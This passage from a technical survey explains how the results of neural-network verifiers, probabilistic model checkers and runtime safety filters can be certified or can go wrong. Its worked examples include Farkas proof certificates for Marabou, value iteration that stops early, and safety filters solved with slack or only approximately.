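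Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou reported no violation for 113 of 180 queries, and the proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed at 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. But a proof is valid only if every leaf passes, and 16 of the 113 proofs had at least one leaf that failed.

The researchers passed the 77 failed cases to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed Marabou's conclusion in each case in under 20 seconds, so only the certificates were wrong. This suggests that it is practical to run a fast approximate solver first and use a slow precise one only for the few cases that fail the check.

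Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average. The real slowdown is probably larger, because the researchers had switched off the bound-tightening methods for which Marabou couldn't yet produce proofs. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that proof production still works with only some of the tool's features, and not with parallel solving. The 2022 version also simplified each query before it started recording the proof, so checking the proof could not reveal an error in that step.

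### Proving the checker correct

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives two conditions for this approach to work. The checker must be much simpler than the verifier, and its code must have strong guarantees of correctness. Marabou's original checker meets only the first condition. It is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle cause it to accept a false proof.

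*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a new checker written in Imandra, a programming language that also lets users prove theorems about their programs. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length. It can read the floating-point numbers in a certificate without rounding them, because every floating-point number is exactly equal to a fraction.

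They proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a leaf's multipliers, the constraints at that leaf have no solution. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that each of Marabou's eight ReLU rules is valid. They have not yet combined these results to prove that whenever the whole program accepts a proof tree, there is no violation.

On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, both checkers accepted every proof. The original checker took about 0.05 seconds on average. The exact checker, written in Imandra, took about 106 seconds, some 2,000 times as long and far longer than finding the proof. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the checkers to data structures that make the Imandra program easy to reason about but slow to run, so a faster version may be possible.

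### Making certificates smaller

Large proofs can also exhaust a computer's memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) gave Marabou 16 GB of memory for each of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, and it ran out on 57. Marabou used much of the memory to store lemmas it never needed.

Their solution starts at each leaf and works backwards to find the lemmas that its certificate uses. It then removes even some of those, if the certificate has a margin. Suppose the checker's total for a leaf is −2, and one lemma contributes −1 by tightening a bound. Without the lemma, the total is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can go. (As printed, the algorithm also allows removals that bring the total to exactly zero, which proves nothing. A checker would reject the shortened proof, so the slip can't lead to a false verdict.)

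The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average across six benchmarks and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but it added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. On ACAS Xu, removing only the unused lemmas worked best. The number of solved queries rose from 123 to 151, and no query ran out of memory, although 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that a smaller, simplified network is safe, and the other shows that this network covers everything the original can do. The paper describes this as work in progress.

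Two papers from December 2025 would make certificates independent of any particular solver. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines certificates made of fractions, which any solver could produce and a checker could verify exactly. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, designs a verifier that uses such certificates and can reuse a bound proved in one branch as a lemma in others. The design requires the terms of a Farkas certificate to cancel exactly. Rounded multipliers rarely achieve this, but adding multiples of the variable bounds can cancel the leftover terms. In the earlier example, adding 0.001 times $x\le10$ and 0.002 times $y\le10$ does so. Gokavarapu proves the design sound and outlines how to test it on standard benchmarks.

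Isac and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a single input is enough to prove a violation, but proving that there is none may require a long certificate. If every safe ReLU network had a proof of reasonable length, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The proof tree can double in size with every ReLU that the verifier has to split. Checking is fast relative to the length of the proof, but it can still take too long if the proof is enormous.

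### Solvers without certificates

Many verdicts still come without a certificate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but doesn't have to prove that a property holds. If two tools disagree, the organizers accept the reported violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. A false "safe" verdict can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

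Even a counterexample can be hard to judge when it barely violates the property. In earlier years, the organizers allowed a small tolerance on all the constraints, so in principle they could accept both a proof that a property held and a counterexample to that property. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that answered "safe". The organizers run the network with one fixed version of the software, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the implementation.

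For solvers without certificates, one can try to prove the solver itself correct. *TorchLean* (2026) does this for interval bounds in the proof assistant Lean, but its version of α,β-CROWN's full search is unfinished. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) prove that the part of the verifier VeRAPAk that divides up the input region always finishes and works correctly, but the verifier also relies on interchangeable subroutines outside that part. With a proof about the program, nobody needs to store or check a certificate for each answer. But the proof must be updated whenever the program changes, whereas a checker can stay the same while the solver changes.

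Komendantskaya adds that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees also lack certificates. Checking their results would require formal proofs about probability, which are much more complicated than adding up linear constraints.

### What the check covers

A checker confirms a claim about the network and the property in its input file, but the meaning of that file can itself be uncertain. Ladner and colleagues explain that the original version of VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties, had no well-defined syntax. Each tool had its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different inputs. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

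An exact check also normally applies to the ideal network, so it doesn't cover rounding errors on the machine that runs it. The network is usually only part of a larger system, and Komendantskaya separates three claims that a full proof has to connect: that the network has some property, that it still behaves properly once other code has scaled its inputs and outputs, and that the whole program is therefore safe. A Farkas certificate supports only the first.

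Her example is a car that approaches another from behind. If the closing speed is $v$ and the car can brake at rate $B$, it needs a distance of $v^2/(2B)$ to avoid a collision. The network must therefore command braking of at least $B$ while the gap is still at least this large. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and $B=5$ metres per second squared, the distance is 10 metres. Suppose a verifier proves that the network always brakes as required, and an exact checker confirms the proof. If the brakes are wet and slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres and will hit the other car if it starts braking at a gap of 11 metres. The proof is still correct, because it covers only the braking that the network commands.

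## What goes wrong when the computation of a failure probability stops early?

Brakes wear out, sensors miss readings and wireless messages get lost, so for many systems we can prove only that failure is unlikely. Programs called *probabilistic model checkers* compute the probability of failure. They usually work on a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, one or more possible actions in each state, and the probabilities of the next state for each action. Some states count as failures. A policy specifies the action in every state, which determines the probability that the system ever fails. A safety guarantee usually concerns the largest such probability over all policies, so that it holds whatever choices the system or its users make.

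The usual algorithm is *value iteration*. It gives every state $s$ a number $x(s)$, which starts at 1 for failure states and 0 for all others. For each state that isn't a failure, it then repeatedly computes

$$x_{\text{new}}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s'),$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. After $k$ iterations, $x(s)$ is the largest probability of failing within $k$ steps. These numbers never decrease, and they approach the true failure probabilities in the limit. Linear programming can compute the exact answer in polynomial time, while value iteration may need exponentially many iterations. However, *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that value iteration is often faster on common benchmarks, and most modern tools use it.

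The computation traditionally stops once no number changes by more than a chosen tolerance from one iteration to the next.

### A small change can hide a large error

Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.00005 per step, reaches permanent safety with the same probability, and otherwise stays in the same state. Failure and safety are equally likely, so the true failure probability is 0.5. The first iteration gives

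$$0.00005\times1+0.00005\times0+0.9999\times0=0.00005.$$

With a tolerance of 0.0001, value iteration stops here and returns 0.00005, which is too small by a factor of 10,000. If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 1%, the model checker wrongly reports that the machine meets it.

The reported number is the probability of failing within one step. The machine stays in its state for 10,000 steps on average, so each iteration adds only a tiny part of the total, and the remaining error is about 10,000 times the last change. With a tolerance of 0.000001, the program runs for about 39,000 iterations and reports 0.49, which is still off by 0.01. Some tools divide the change by the current value before comparing it with the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, they stop at 0.25. No fixed tolerance works for every model, because some machine will always leave its state too slowly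 for it.

The backward error here is small in absolute terms but large in relative terms. The answer 0.00005 is exact for a machine that fails with probability 0.0000000025 per step. That probability differs from the real per-step probability by less than 0.00005, but it is 20,000 times smaller.

*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports that two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, stopped too early on a small model. The true answer was 0.75, but both returned 0.7248 with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497. According to *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021), tools had used such a tolerance to decide when to stop for about a decade before Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that it does not bound the error.

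Value iteration approaches the true failure probability from below, so stopping early always makes failure look less likely than it is.

### Bounds from both sides

*Interval iteration* runs the same calculation twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The first run gives lower bounds and the second gives upper bounds. In the example, the bounds after $n$ iterations are

$$\tfrac12\,(1-0.9999^n)\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12\,(1+0.9999^n).$$

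After $n$ iterations, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the failure probability is $0.9999^n$. Both bounds are valid at every iteration, so stopping early leaves a wide interval rather than a false answer. The interval is $[0.00005,\,0.99995]$ after one iteration, and the gap takes about 92,000 iterations to fall to 0.0001.

Answering a yes-or-no question about the failure probability often takes fewer iterations than calculating it precisely. The program can show that the machine violates a limit of 1% after about 200 iterations, when the lower bound passes 1%. Showing that it meets a limit of 60% takes about 16,000, because the upper bound has to fall below 60%. The closer the limit is to 50%, the longer the calculation takes.

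The number of iterations has a general bound, but it can be enormous. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the gap after $nI$ iterations is at most $(1-\eta^I)^n$, where $\eta$ is the smallest transition probability and $I$ is a number of steps within which the system has some chance of reaching a final state under every policy. The example has $\eta=0.00005$ and $I=1$, so the bound on iterations is 184,000, twice as many as necessary. With $\eta=0.1$ and $I=10$, it is almost a trillion. Most real models converge far sooner, but Hartmanns mentions a benchmark with only 41 states, built to converge slowly, that takes 7 million iterations.

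### Loops that a policy never has to leave

Sometimes the upper bound never converges. Suppose a state has two actions. Waiting changes nothing, while pressing a button leads to failure or permanent safety with equal probability. The largest failure probability is 0.5. The lower bound reaches it in one iteration, but the upper bound starts at 1 and becomes

$$\max(1,\;0.5)=1$$

at every iteration. The state's own upper bound keeps itself at 1, because waiting leads back to the same state.

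A set of states like this, in which some policy can keep the system forever, is called an *end component*. The machine in the earlier example also loops, but it is certain to leave eventually, so its upper bound does converge. Value iteration from below still approaches the right answer when there is an end component, because it starts below every solution of the equations and approaches the smallest one.

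For the largest failure probability, the program can fix this by merging each end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that can leave it. In the example, this removes the waiting action, and the upper bound immediately falls to 0.5. If no action can leave, the system stays there forever without failing, so the program sets the failure probability to 0. For the smallest failure probability, any end component without a failure state gets 0, because some policy keeps the system there forever. The program can find all the end components by checking which transitions are possible, without calculating with their probabilities, so rounding can't affect this step.

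Merging doesn't work in a *stochastic game*, where an opponent chooses some of the actions, because states in the same end component can have different values (Azeem, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025, *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*). Algorithms for games instead select groups of states, lower the upper bounds in each group to the value of the best action that leaves it, and reselect the groups as the estimates improve. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2023) extended such guarantees to games about total and long-run average reward.

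### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Interval iteration spends most of its 92,000 iterations on the same loop. *Sound value iteration*, which Quatmann and Katoen introduced, instead works out what the repetition adds up to. Take a model with one action per state, and call a state undecided if the system has not failed there but still could. After $k$ iterations, the algorithm knows two probabilities for each undecided state $s$:

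- $r_k(s)$, the probability of failing within $k$ steps;
- $q_k(s)$, the probability of still being in an undecided state after $k$ steps.

Let $u$ be the highest true failure probability of any undecided state, and let $s$ be a state that has it. From $s$, the system either fails within $k$ steps or is still undecided and then fails with a probability of at most $u$. Therefore

$$u\le r_k(s)+q_k(s)\,u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\le\frac{r_k(s)}{1-q_k(s)}.$$

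The worst state is unknown, so the algorithm uses the largest value of this ratio over all undecided states as its upper bound. The smallest value gives a lower bound by the same argument. The machine has only one undecided state, with $r_1=0.00005$ and $q_1=0.9999$. Both bounds are $0.00005/0.0001=0.5$, so the algorithm finds the exact answer in one iteration.

The gain is smaller in most models, which have many undecided states with different ratios. On 130 benchmark problems, Quatmann and Katoen found that sound value iteration needed fewer iterations than interval iteration in almost every case and was about 20% faster on average. Their original method requires removing end components first, but Azeem and colleagues extended it to models that contain them.

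*Optimistic value iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) starts with ordinary value iteration, which often comes close to the right answer but doesn't show how close. It then adds a small amount to each result to get a guess $u$ at an upper bound, and applies the update once. If no state's value goes up, $u$ is a true upper bound. This is because further updates can't raise the values, or take them below those that ordinary value iteration reaches from 0, which converge to the true probabilities.

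In the example, value iteration stops at 0.00005, and adding the tolerance gives a guess of 0.00015. One update raises the guess to about 0.0002, so the check fails and the program resumes with a stricter tolerance. No guess can pass until the lower value reaches 0.4999, after about 85,000 iterations. The method saves little time on a slow model like this one, but it prevents the false answer.

Optimistic value iteration did better on 94 benchmark problems. It usually took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration, and in many of the cases where it took longer than that, ordinary value iteration gave a wrong answer. When all the methods started from the same simplified models, it was faster than interval and sound value iteration on most problems. Hartmanns and Kaminski acknowledge that the method may never finish on some models, although it finished on every benchmark they tried.

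The check can also serve as a certificate. For the machine, the guess 0.51 becomes

$$0.00005+0.9999\times0.51=0.509999,$$

which is smaller, so 0.51 is a valid upper bound however anyone found it. Lower bounds need more evidence. In a state where the system can only wait, a value of 1 also passes the corresponding test, even though the system never fails. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, therefore add a number to each state that proves a failure state is reachable from it. To show that failure is unlikely enough, the upper bound is sufficient.

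### Rounding the bounds

All these arguments assume exact arithmetic. Model checkers normally use double precision because exact fractions grow too long during the iterations. Hartmanns tested a small model with a failure probability of $\tfrac12+10^{-18}$ against a limit of $\tfrac12$. PRISM, Storm and mcsta could all wrongly report that the model met the limit, even with settings that were supposed to guarantee correct results.

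An excess of $10^{-18}$ doesn't matter by itself, and it is tiny next to the error of almost 0.5 from stopping early. But slow models magnify rounding errors just as they magnify the last change. If the example ran in single precision with outward rounding, its two bounds would stop moving while still more than 0.001 apart, because each iteration would improve them by less than the spacing between representable numbers. In double precision, they would get within a few trillionths of each other.

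Hartmanns applied outward rounding to interval iteration in mcsta. The gap between the bounds then includes the rounding error, so nobody has to estimate it in advance. If the bounds stop changing before the interval is as narrow as the user asked for, the program stops and returns the wider interval. When the allowed failure probability lies inside that interval, the answer is "unknown".

How much safe rounding slows the computation depends on how the processor switches between rounding up and rounding down. Hartmanns measured the slowdown on 31 benchmark problems and four computers. On a recent Intel laptop, switching for every state roughly doubled the running time, and switching with the standard C function was much slower still. Updating all the lower bounds before all the upper bounds removed nearly all the switching time, though this order could itself take up to twice as long. Newer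 processors have AVX-512 instructions, which specify the rounding direction for each operation. With these, safe rounding added almost no running time.

A program can contain mistakes even if its method is correct. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration had a subtle omission that affected only 1 of 78 benchmark models. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove interval iteration correct, from the theory of Markov decision processes down to compilable low-level code. They first proved the algorithm correct for real numbers. They then replaced each real number with a floating-point number at or below it for lower bounds and at or above it for upper bounds, and proved that every operation preserves this relation.

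The verified code ran inside mcsta on 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states. It was about as fast as two unverified versions, one of which used ordinary rounding, and it reached a gap of $10^{-6}$ between its lower and upper bounds on every problem. It used about 20% more memory than the version with ordinary rounding. The proof guarantees that the true probability lies between the bounds, but not that floating-point bounds will converge. It also doesn't cover the code that reads the model, merges the end components and converts the probabilities to floating-point numbers.

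Chatterjee and colleagues check the results instead of verifying the solver. Their checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, uses exact fractions. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, because a small rounding error can move a value in the wrong direction. Safe rounding helped, as did mixing a little of the old value into each new one so that values change more steadily. Using either interval iteration with these changes or an exact solver, they certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Producing a certificate typically made interval iteration take 1.5 to 4 times as long. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, but producing certificates for models with more than ten million states usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

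### Discounted values and greedy policies

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, value iteration has a reliable stopping rule. Each update multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so if the last change was at most $d$, the remaining error is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 99 times $d$. Discounted values can also be given lower and upper bounds that remain valid at every iteration, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) does for systems that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

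An agent with a *greedy* policy picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. By Singh and Yee's bound, it loses at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ if the estimates are off by at most $e$ in every state, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a short proof. The error changes the apparent worth of each action by at most $\gamma e$, so a greedy choice is worse than the best action by at most $2\gamma e$. The agent then reaches another state, where it can make the same kind of mistake again. If $D$ is the largest loss from any state, then

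$$D\le2\gamma e+\gamma D,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for agents that take risk into account instead of maximizing the average.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $e=0.01$, the bound is 1.98. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is between 0 and 100, so a loss of 1.98 is about 2% of the range. But if the estimates are off by 1% of the whole range, $e$ is 1 and the bound is 198, which is useless because no policy can lose more than 100.

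The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as a condition number because it is the most that a change in every reward can be multiplied by in the total. In the failure example, the probability of staying, 0.9999, replaces $\gamma$, so the factor is $1/0.0001=10{,}000$. In a state where the system can only wait, the probability of staying is 1 and the factor is infinite. The equation for that state's value is then $x=x$, which every number satisfies.

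A greedy policy can have the same problem even when the values are exact. Suppose an agent wants to reach safety, and it can either wait or press a button that leads to safety or failure with equal probability. Without discounting, pressing the button is worth 0.5, and so is waiting, because it leads back to the same state, which is worth 0.5. A greedy policy that breaks the tie in favour of waiting never reaches safety.

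Discounting would break this tie, but it also changes what the program computes. At $\gamma=0.99$, the machine's discounted failure probability is about 0.005 instead of 0.5. The calculation is much easier because the magnification factor falls from 10,000 to 99. However, a failure 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

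## Does a safety filter still protect when its optimization is only roughly solved?

A *safety filter* works while a system runs, unlike a model checker, which analyses the system before anyone uses it. At every step, a learned policy proposes an action. If the action violates a safety condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition. The policy can be any neural network, because the guarantee comes from the filter.

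Finding the nearest action is an optimization problem that a computer has to solve at every step. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) built a filter that has only 150 microseconds per step to control an electric motor. With deadlines like this, a solver may have to stop before it reaches the exact answer.

### Feasible and optimal actions

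The safety condition usually comes from a barrier function $h$. For many machines, the rate of change of $h$ depends linearly on the action $u$. The condition $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$ then takes the form $g^\top u\ge b$, where $g$ and $b$ depend only on the current state. The filter solves

$$\text{minimize } \sum_i w_i\,(u_i-\hat u_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g^\top u\ge b,\quad u_i^{\min}\le u_i\le u_i^{\max}.$$

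Here $\hat u$ is the proposed action, the weights $w_i$ set the penalty for changing each input, and the last constraints are the physical limits of the motors or brakes. This is a *quadratic program*, meaning the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear.

An action is feasible if it satisfies the constraints, and optimal if it is also the feasible action closest to the proposed one. The safety proof uses only the constraints. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) relies on this in a traffic filter, where any feasible action preserves the guarantee, even if it is not optimal.

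When a safety filter intervenes, the optimal action normally lies exactly on the edge of what is allowed, so even a tiny error can put the solver's answer on the wrong side. Suppose a cart is 100 cm from a line it must not cross, and the filter requires each step to leave at least 80% of the current distance. The policy proposes moving 40 cm forward, and the nearest allowed move is 20 cm. If the solver returns 15 cm, the cart is safe but moves less than it could have, whereas 21 cm breaks the rule even though it is closer to the optimum.

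### How far the cart can go

Let $x_k$ be the distance to the line after $k$ steps. The exact rule is $x_{k+1}\ge(1-a)\,x_k$, with $a=0.2$ in the example. If each solution misses the rule by at most $\varepsilon$, we only know that

$$x_{k+1}\ge(1-a)\,x_k-\varepsilon.$$

Applying this $n$ times gives

$$x_n\;\ge\;(1-a)^n x_0-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\big(1-(1-a)^n\big),$$

and the right side approaches $-\varepsilon/a$. With $\varepsilon=1$ cm, the cart can end up 5 cm past the line. Starting from 100 cm, it can cross the line at the fourteenth step.

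The overshoot stops growing at 5 cm because the rule also requires the cart to move back once it has crossed the line. At $-5$ cm, the next position must be at least $-4$ cm, so a miss of 1 cm leaves the cart where it is. This assumes that the cart can reverse and that the filter keeps working past the line.

The factor $1/a$ acts as a condition number. With $a=0.05$, the same 1 cm error could take the cart 20 cm past the line. With $a=1$, the overshoot is only 1 cm, but the rule lets the policy drive to the line in one step. Wabersich and colleagues recommend small values of $a$ for machines with slow actuators or noisy sensors, because the filter then intervenes earlier and more smoothly. However, small values also make the filter most sensitive to repeated solver errors.

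The traffic filter uses the same formula. Its final check accepts an action that misses a condition by up to 0.4 mm, and its version of $a$ is at least 0.1, so the guaranteed distance to the lane edge falls by at most 4 mm. The guaranteed distance between two vehicles that each compute their own action falls by at most 8 mm. The filter keeps vehicles 2 cm from the lane edge and 10 cm from each other, which more than covers both losses.

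### Demanding a little more

We can restore the cart's guarantee by asking the solver for $\varepsilon$ more than we need:

$$x_{k+1}\ge(1-a)\,x_k+\varepsilon.$$

If the filter enforces a rule that is stricter by $\varepsilon$, a solution that violates it by at most $\varepsilon$ still satisfies the original rule, so the cart never crosses the line. Engineers call this *constraint tightening*.

The cost appears near the line. Subtracting $\varepsilon/a$ from both sides turns the tightened rule into

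$$x_{k+1}-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\;\ge\;(1-a)\Big(x_k-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\Big),$$

which is the original rule with the line moved 5 cm toward the cart. If the solver happens to be exact, a cart that starts farther away never gets closer than 5 cm. A cart that starts 2 cm from the line has to back up to at least 2.6 cm. If it can't reverse, no action satisfies the tightened rule, even though standing still would be perfectly safe.

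If we only care about not crossing the line, we can keep the original rule and also require the next distance to be at least $\varepsilon$. This gives up 1 cm of space instead of 5, but the cart may approach the line slightly faster than the original rule allows.

Tightening requires a worst-case bound on the error. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*, design barrier functions for linear systems with random disturbances. If the disturbances are bounded, their method can guarantee safety forever. If arbitrarily large disturbances are possible, the system will eventually leave the safe set with probability one, so the method can only bound the probability of leaving within a fixed time. The same limitation applies to a solver whose errors are usually small but have no known bound.

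The measured state can be wrong too. In *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026), the filter works with an estimate of the state and in effect enlarges every obstacle by a bound on the estimation error. The bound comes from calibration runs in which the true state is known. With 99 runs, for example, one records the largest error in each and uses the 95th smallest of these values as the bound. If the next run is statistically like the calibration runs, there is at least a 95% probability that its error stays within the bound at every sampling time. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic and covers a limited time. A larger bound also shrinks the region that the filter can certify as safe.

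### When no action satisfies the condition

An exact solver can't help if the filter's problem has no solution, which can happen when the safety rule is badly chosen. Suppose a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 10 metres per second, and the filter lets the gap shrink by at most 20% every 0.1 seconds. The car covers 1 metre per step, so the rule doesn't require braking until the gap is 5 metres. But at a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop. The solver can return correct answers until the problem has no solution, and by then a collision is unavoidable.

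For linear systems with linear safety limits, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give conditions under which a solution will continue to exist. For other systems, engineers often let the solver break the safety condition at a price. They add a *slack variable* $s$ to the constraint and a penalty to the objective. If the policy always asks the cart to move 40 cm forward and $d$ is the actual move, the problem becomes

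$$\text{minimize } (d-40)^2+\kappa s^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad d\le0.2\,x+s,\quad s\ge0.$$

At $x=100$ cm, the solution has $s=20/(1+\kappa)$, which is positive for every finite $\kappa$, even though a move of 20 cm would satisfy the rule with no slack. The solver uses some slack because the squared penalty for a small violation is almost zero, and the benefit of moving closer to the policy's proposal outweighs it.

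*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that positive slack is not evidence that the original problem had no solution. The safety guarantee holds only while the slack is zero. *Power System CBFs* (2026) gives the same condition for a filter for electricity grids, whose solution approaches the strict filter's only as the penalty on slack grows without limit.

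Slack has the same effect as the error $\varepsilon$ in the cart derivation, always in the unsafe direction. With $\kappa=1{,}000$, the cart stops 2 mm past the line. We can calculate this distance only because we know the policy's largest request and because the cart can always satisfy the rule. If it couldn't, the slack would have to cover the whole shortfall, however large the penalty.

Penalizing $s$ itself instead of its square avoids the unnecessary slack. In this example, any weight above 80 keeps $s$ at exactly zero on the safe side of the line. This penalty doesn't help when the strict problem has no solution. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns a barrier function that takes the machine's limits into account, reports that the slack stayed close to zero throughout its experiments.

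### Keeping a safe action in reserve

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem with a filter that predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked as hard as possible while steering along its lane. The filter finds the smallest safety margin as the vehicles come to a stop, and the rule limits how fast this predicted margin, rather than the current gap, may shrink. If the margin is non-negative now, full braking always satisfies the rule because it follows the path the filter has already found safe, so the filter has a feasible action at every step.

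The solver therefore doesn't have to be reliable. The exact problem is hard because the distances between turning rectangles are complicated functions of the actions. The filter instead solves a quadratic program that uses linear approximations and can include slack, and treats the result only as a suggestion. It then checks the suggestion against the original conditions without slack. If the check fails, the filter adds the violated conditions and tries again, up to three times. After that, it brakes any vehicles that still violate a condition. As with the proof checkers for network verifiers, a bad suggestion reduces performance without compromising safety.

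In simulations of a roundabout and an intersection, the filter prevented every collision that the unfiltered policies would have caused. In tests on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than that of the human drivers.

The guarantee assumes that vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and exchange their positions and routes without delay. It also holds only at the instants when the filter runs, every 0.1 seconds. At the speed limit of 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 metres between checks.

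### Solvers that finish in a known number of steps

General-purpose solvers usually improve an answer repeatedly until it meets a numerical tolerance. It is hard to predict how long this will take, and if the solver fails, it may be unclear whether the problem has no solution or the solver ran into numerical trouble. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) solves both problems for quadratic programs of the form given at the start of this section, which have one linear safety condition, separate limits on each input, and an objective that sums the weighted squared changes.

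One can test whether a solution exists by setting each input to the limit that helps safety most. If the safety condition still fails, no action can satisfy it.

Otherwise, the algorithm starts from the proposed action and moves every input in the safe direction, in proportion to $g_i/w_i$. An input that reaches its limit stays there while the others continue, and the algorithm stops as soon as the condition holds. For example, suppose a car has two brakes, the policy proposes using neither, and the condition is

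$$2u_1+u_2\ge3,\qquad 0\le u_1\le1,\qquad 0\le u_2\le2.$$

With both brakes fully on, the left side is 4, so a solution exists. With equal weights, $u_1$ rises twice as fast as $u_2$, so the front brake reaches its limit at $u_1=1$ and $u_2=0.5$, where the left side is 2.5. The rear brake then increases alone until the left side reaches 3 at $u_2=1$, which gives the solution (1, 1).

With $n$ inputs, there are at most $n$ such changes if the proposed action is within the limits. If the action is outside them, some inputs begin at a limit and leave it later, so there can be up to $2n$ changes.

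These results assume exact arithmetic, but a computer may report that the condition holds when it narrowly fails. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore propose checking the answer with interval arithmetic. The check has three possible outcomes: the action is proven feasible, the problem is proven to have no solution, or the case is unresolved. If the check can't confirm the first answer, the filter can try the action that sets every input to whichever of its limits helps most to meet the condition.

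The algorithm was tested in ordinary arithmetic, without the interval check, on random problems with 4 to 32 inputs. It solved all 1,920 feasible problems and detected all 640 infeasible ones. One of the standard solvers in the comparison failed on seven feasible problems, all close to having no solution. With 32 inputs, the new algorithm took about 0.05 milliseconds and the standard solvers took about 0.5 milliseconds.

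The largest violation in any of its answers was $5.6\times10^{-12}$. If the cart's filter missed by that many metres at every step, the cart could end up 0.03 nanometres past the line, less than the width of an atom. Rounding matters much less here than stopping early, using slack or running out of feasible actions.

The algorithm handles only one safety condition, so it doesn't cover a car that must avoid two obstacles at once. An exact answer at one step also doesn't ensure that the next step will have one. When Autenrieb and colleagues simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces, all 2,200 problems had solutions, and the filter kept the nose angle below its limit at every recorded instant, but they did not prove that this would happen.

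### Learned barrier functions inside the filter

Another way to save time is to replace an expensive barrier function with a neural network. Unless a verifier has confirmed the conditions for the finished network, the filter then enforces a slightly wrong rule. Suppose the learned function $\bar h$ differs from the true $h$ by at most $\varepsilon$, and the solver is exact. The filter enforces

$$\bar h(\text{next state})\ge(1-a)\,\bar h(\text{current state}),$$

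so if $\bar h$ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and $h$ never falls below $-\varepsilon$.

This error isn't divided by $a$, because the filter uses the same wrong function at every step. If the cart's map puts the line 1 cm too far away, the cart can go 1 cm past the real line, compared with 5 cm if the solver misses by 1 cm at every step. The smaller overshoot is guaranteed only if the learned rule has a solution at every step, but a slightly wrong function may no longer be a valid barrier function.

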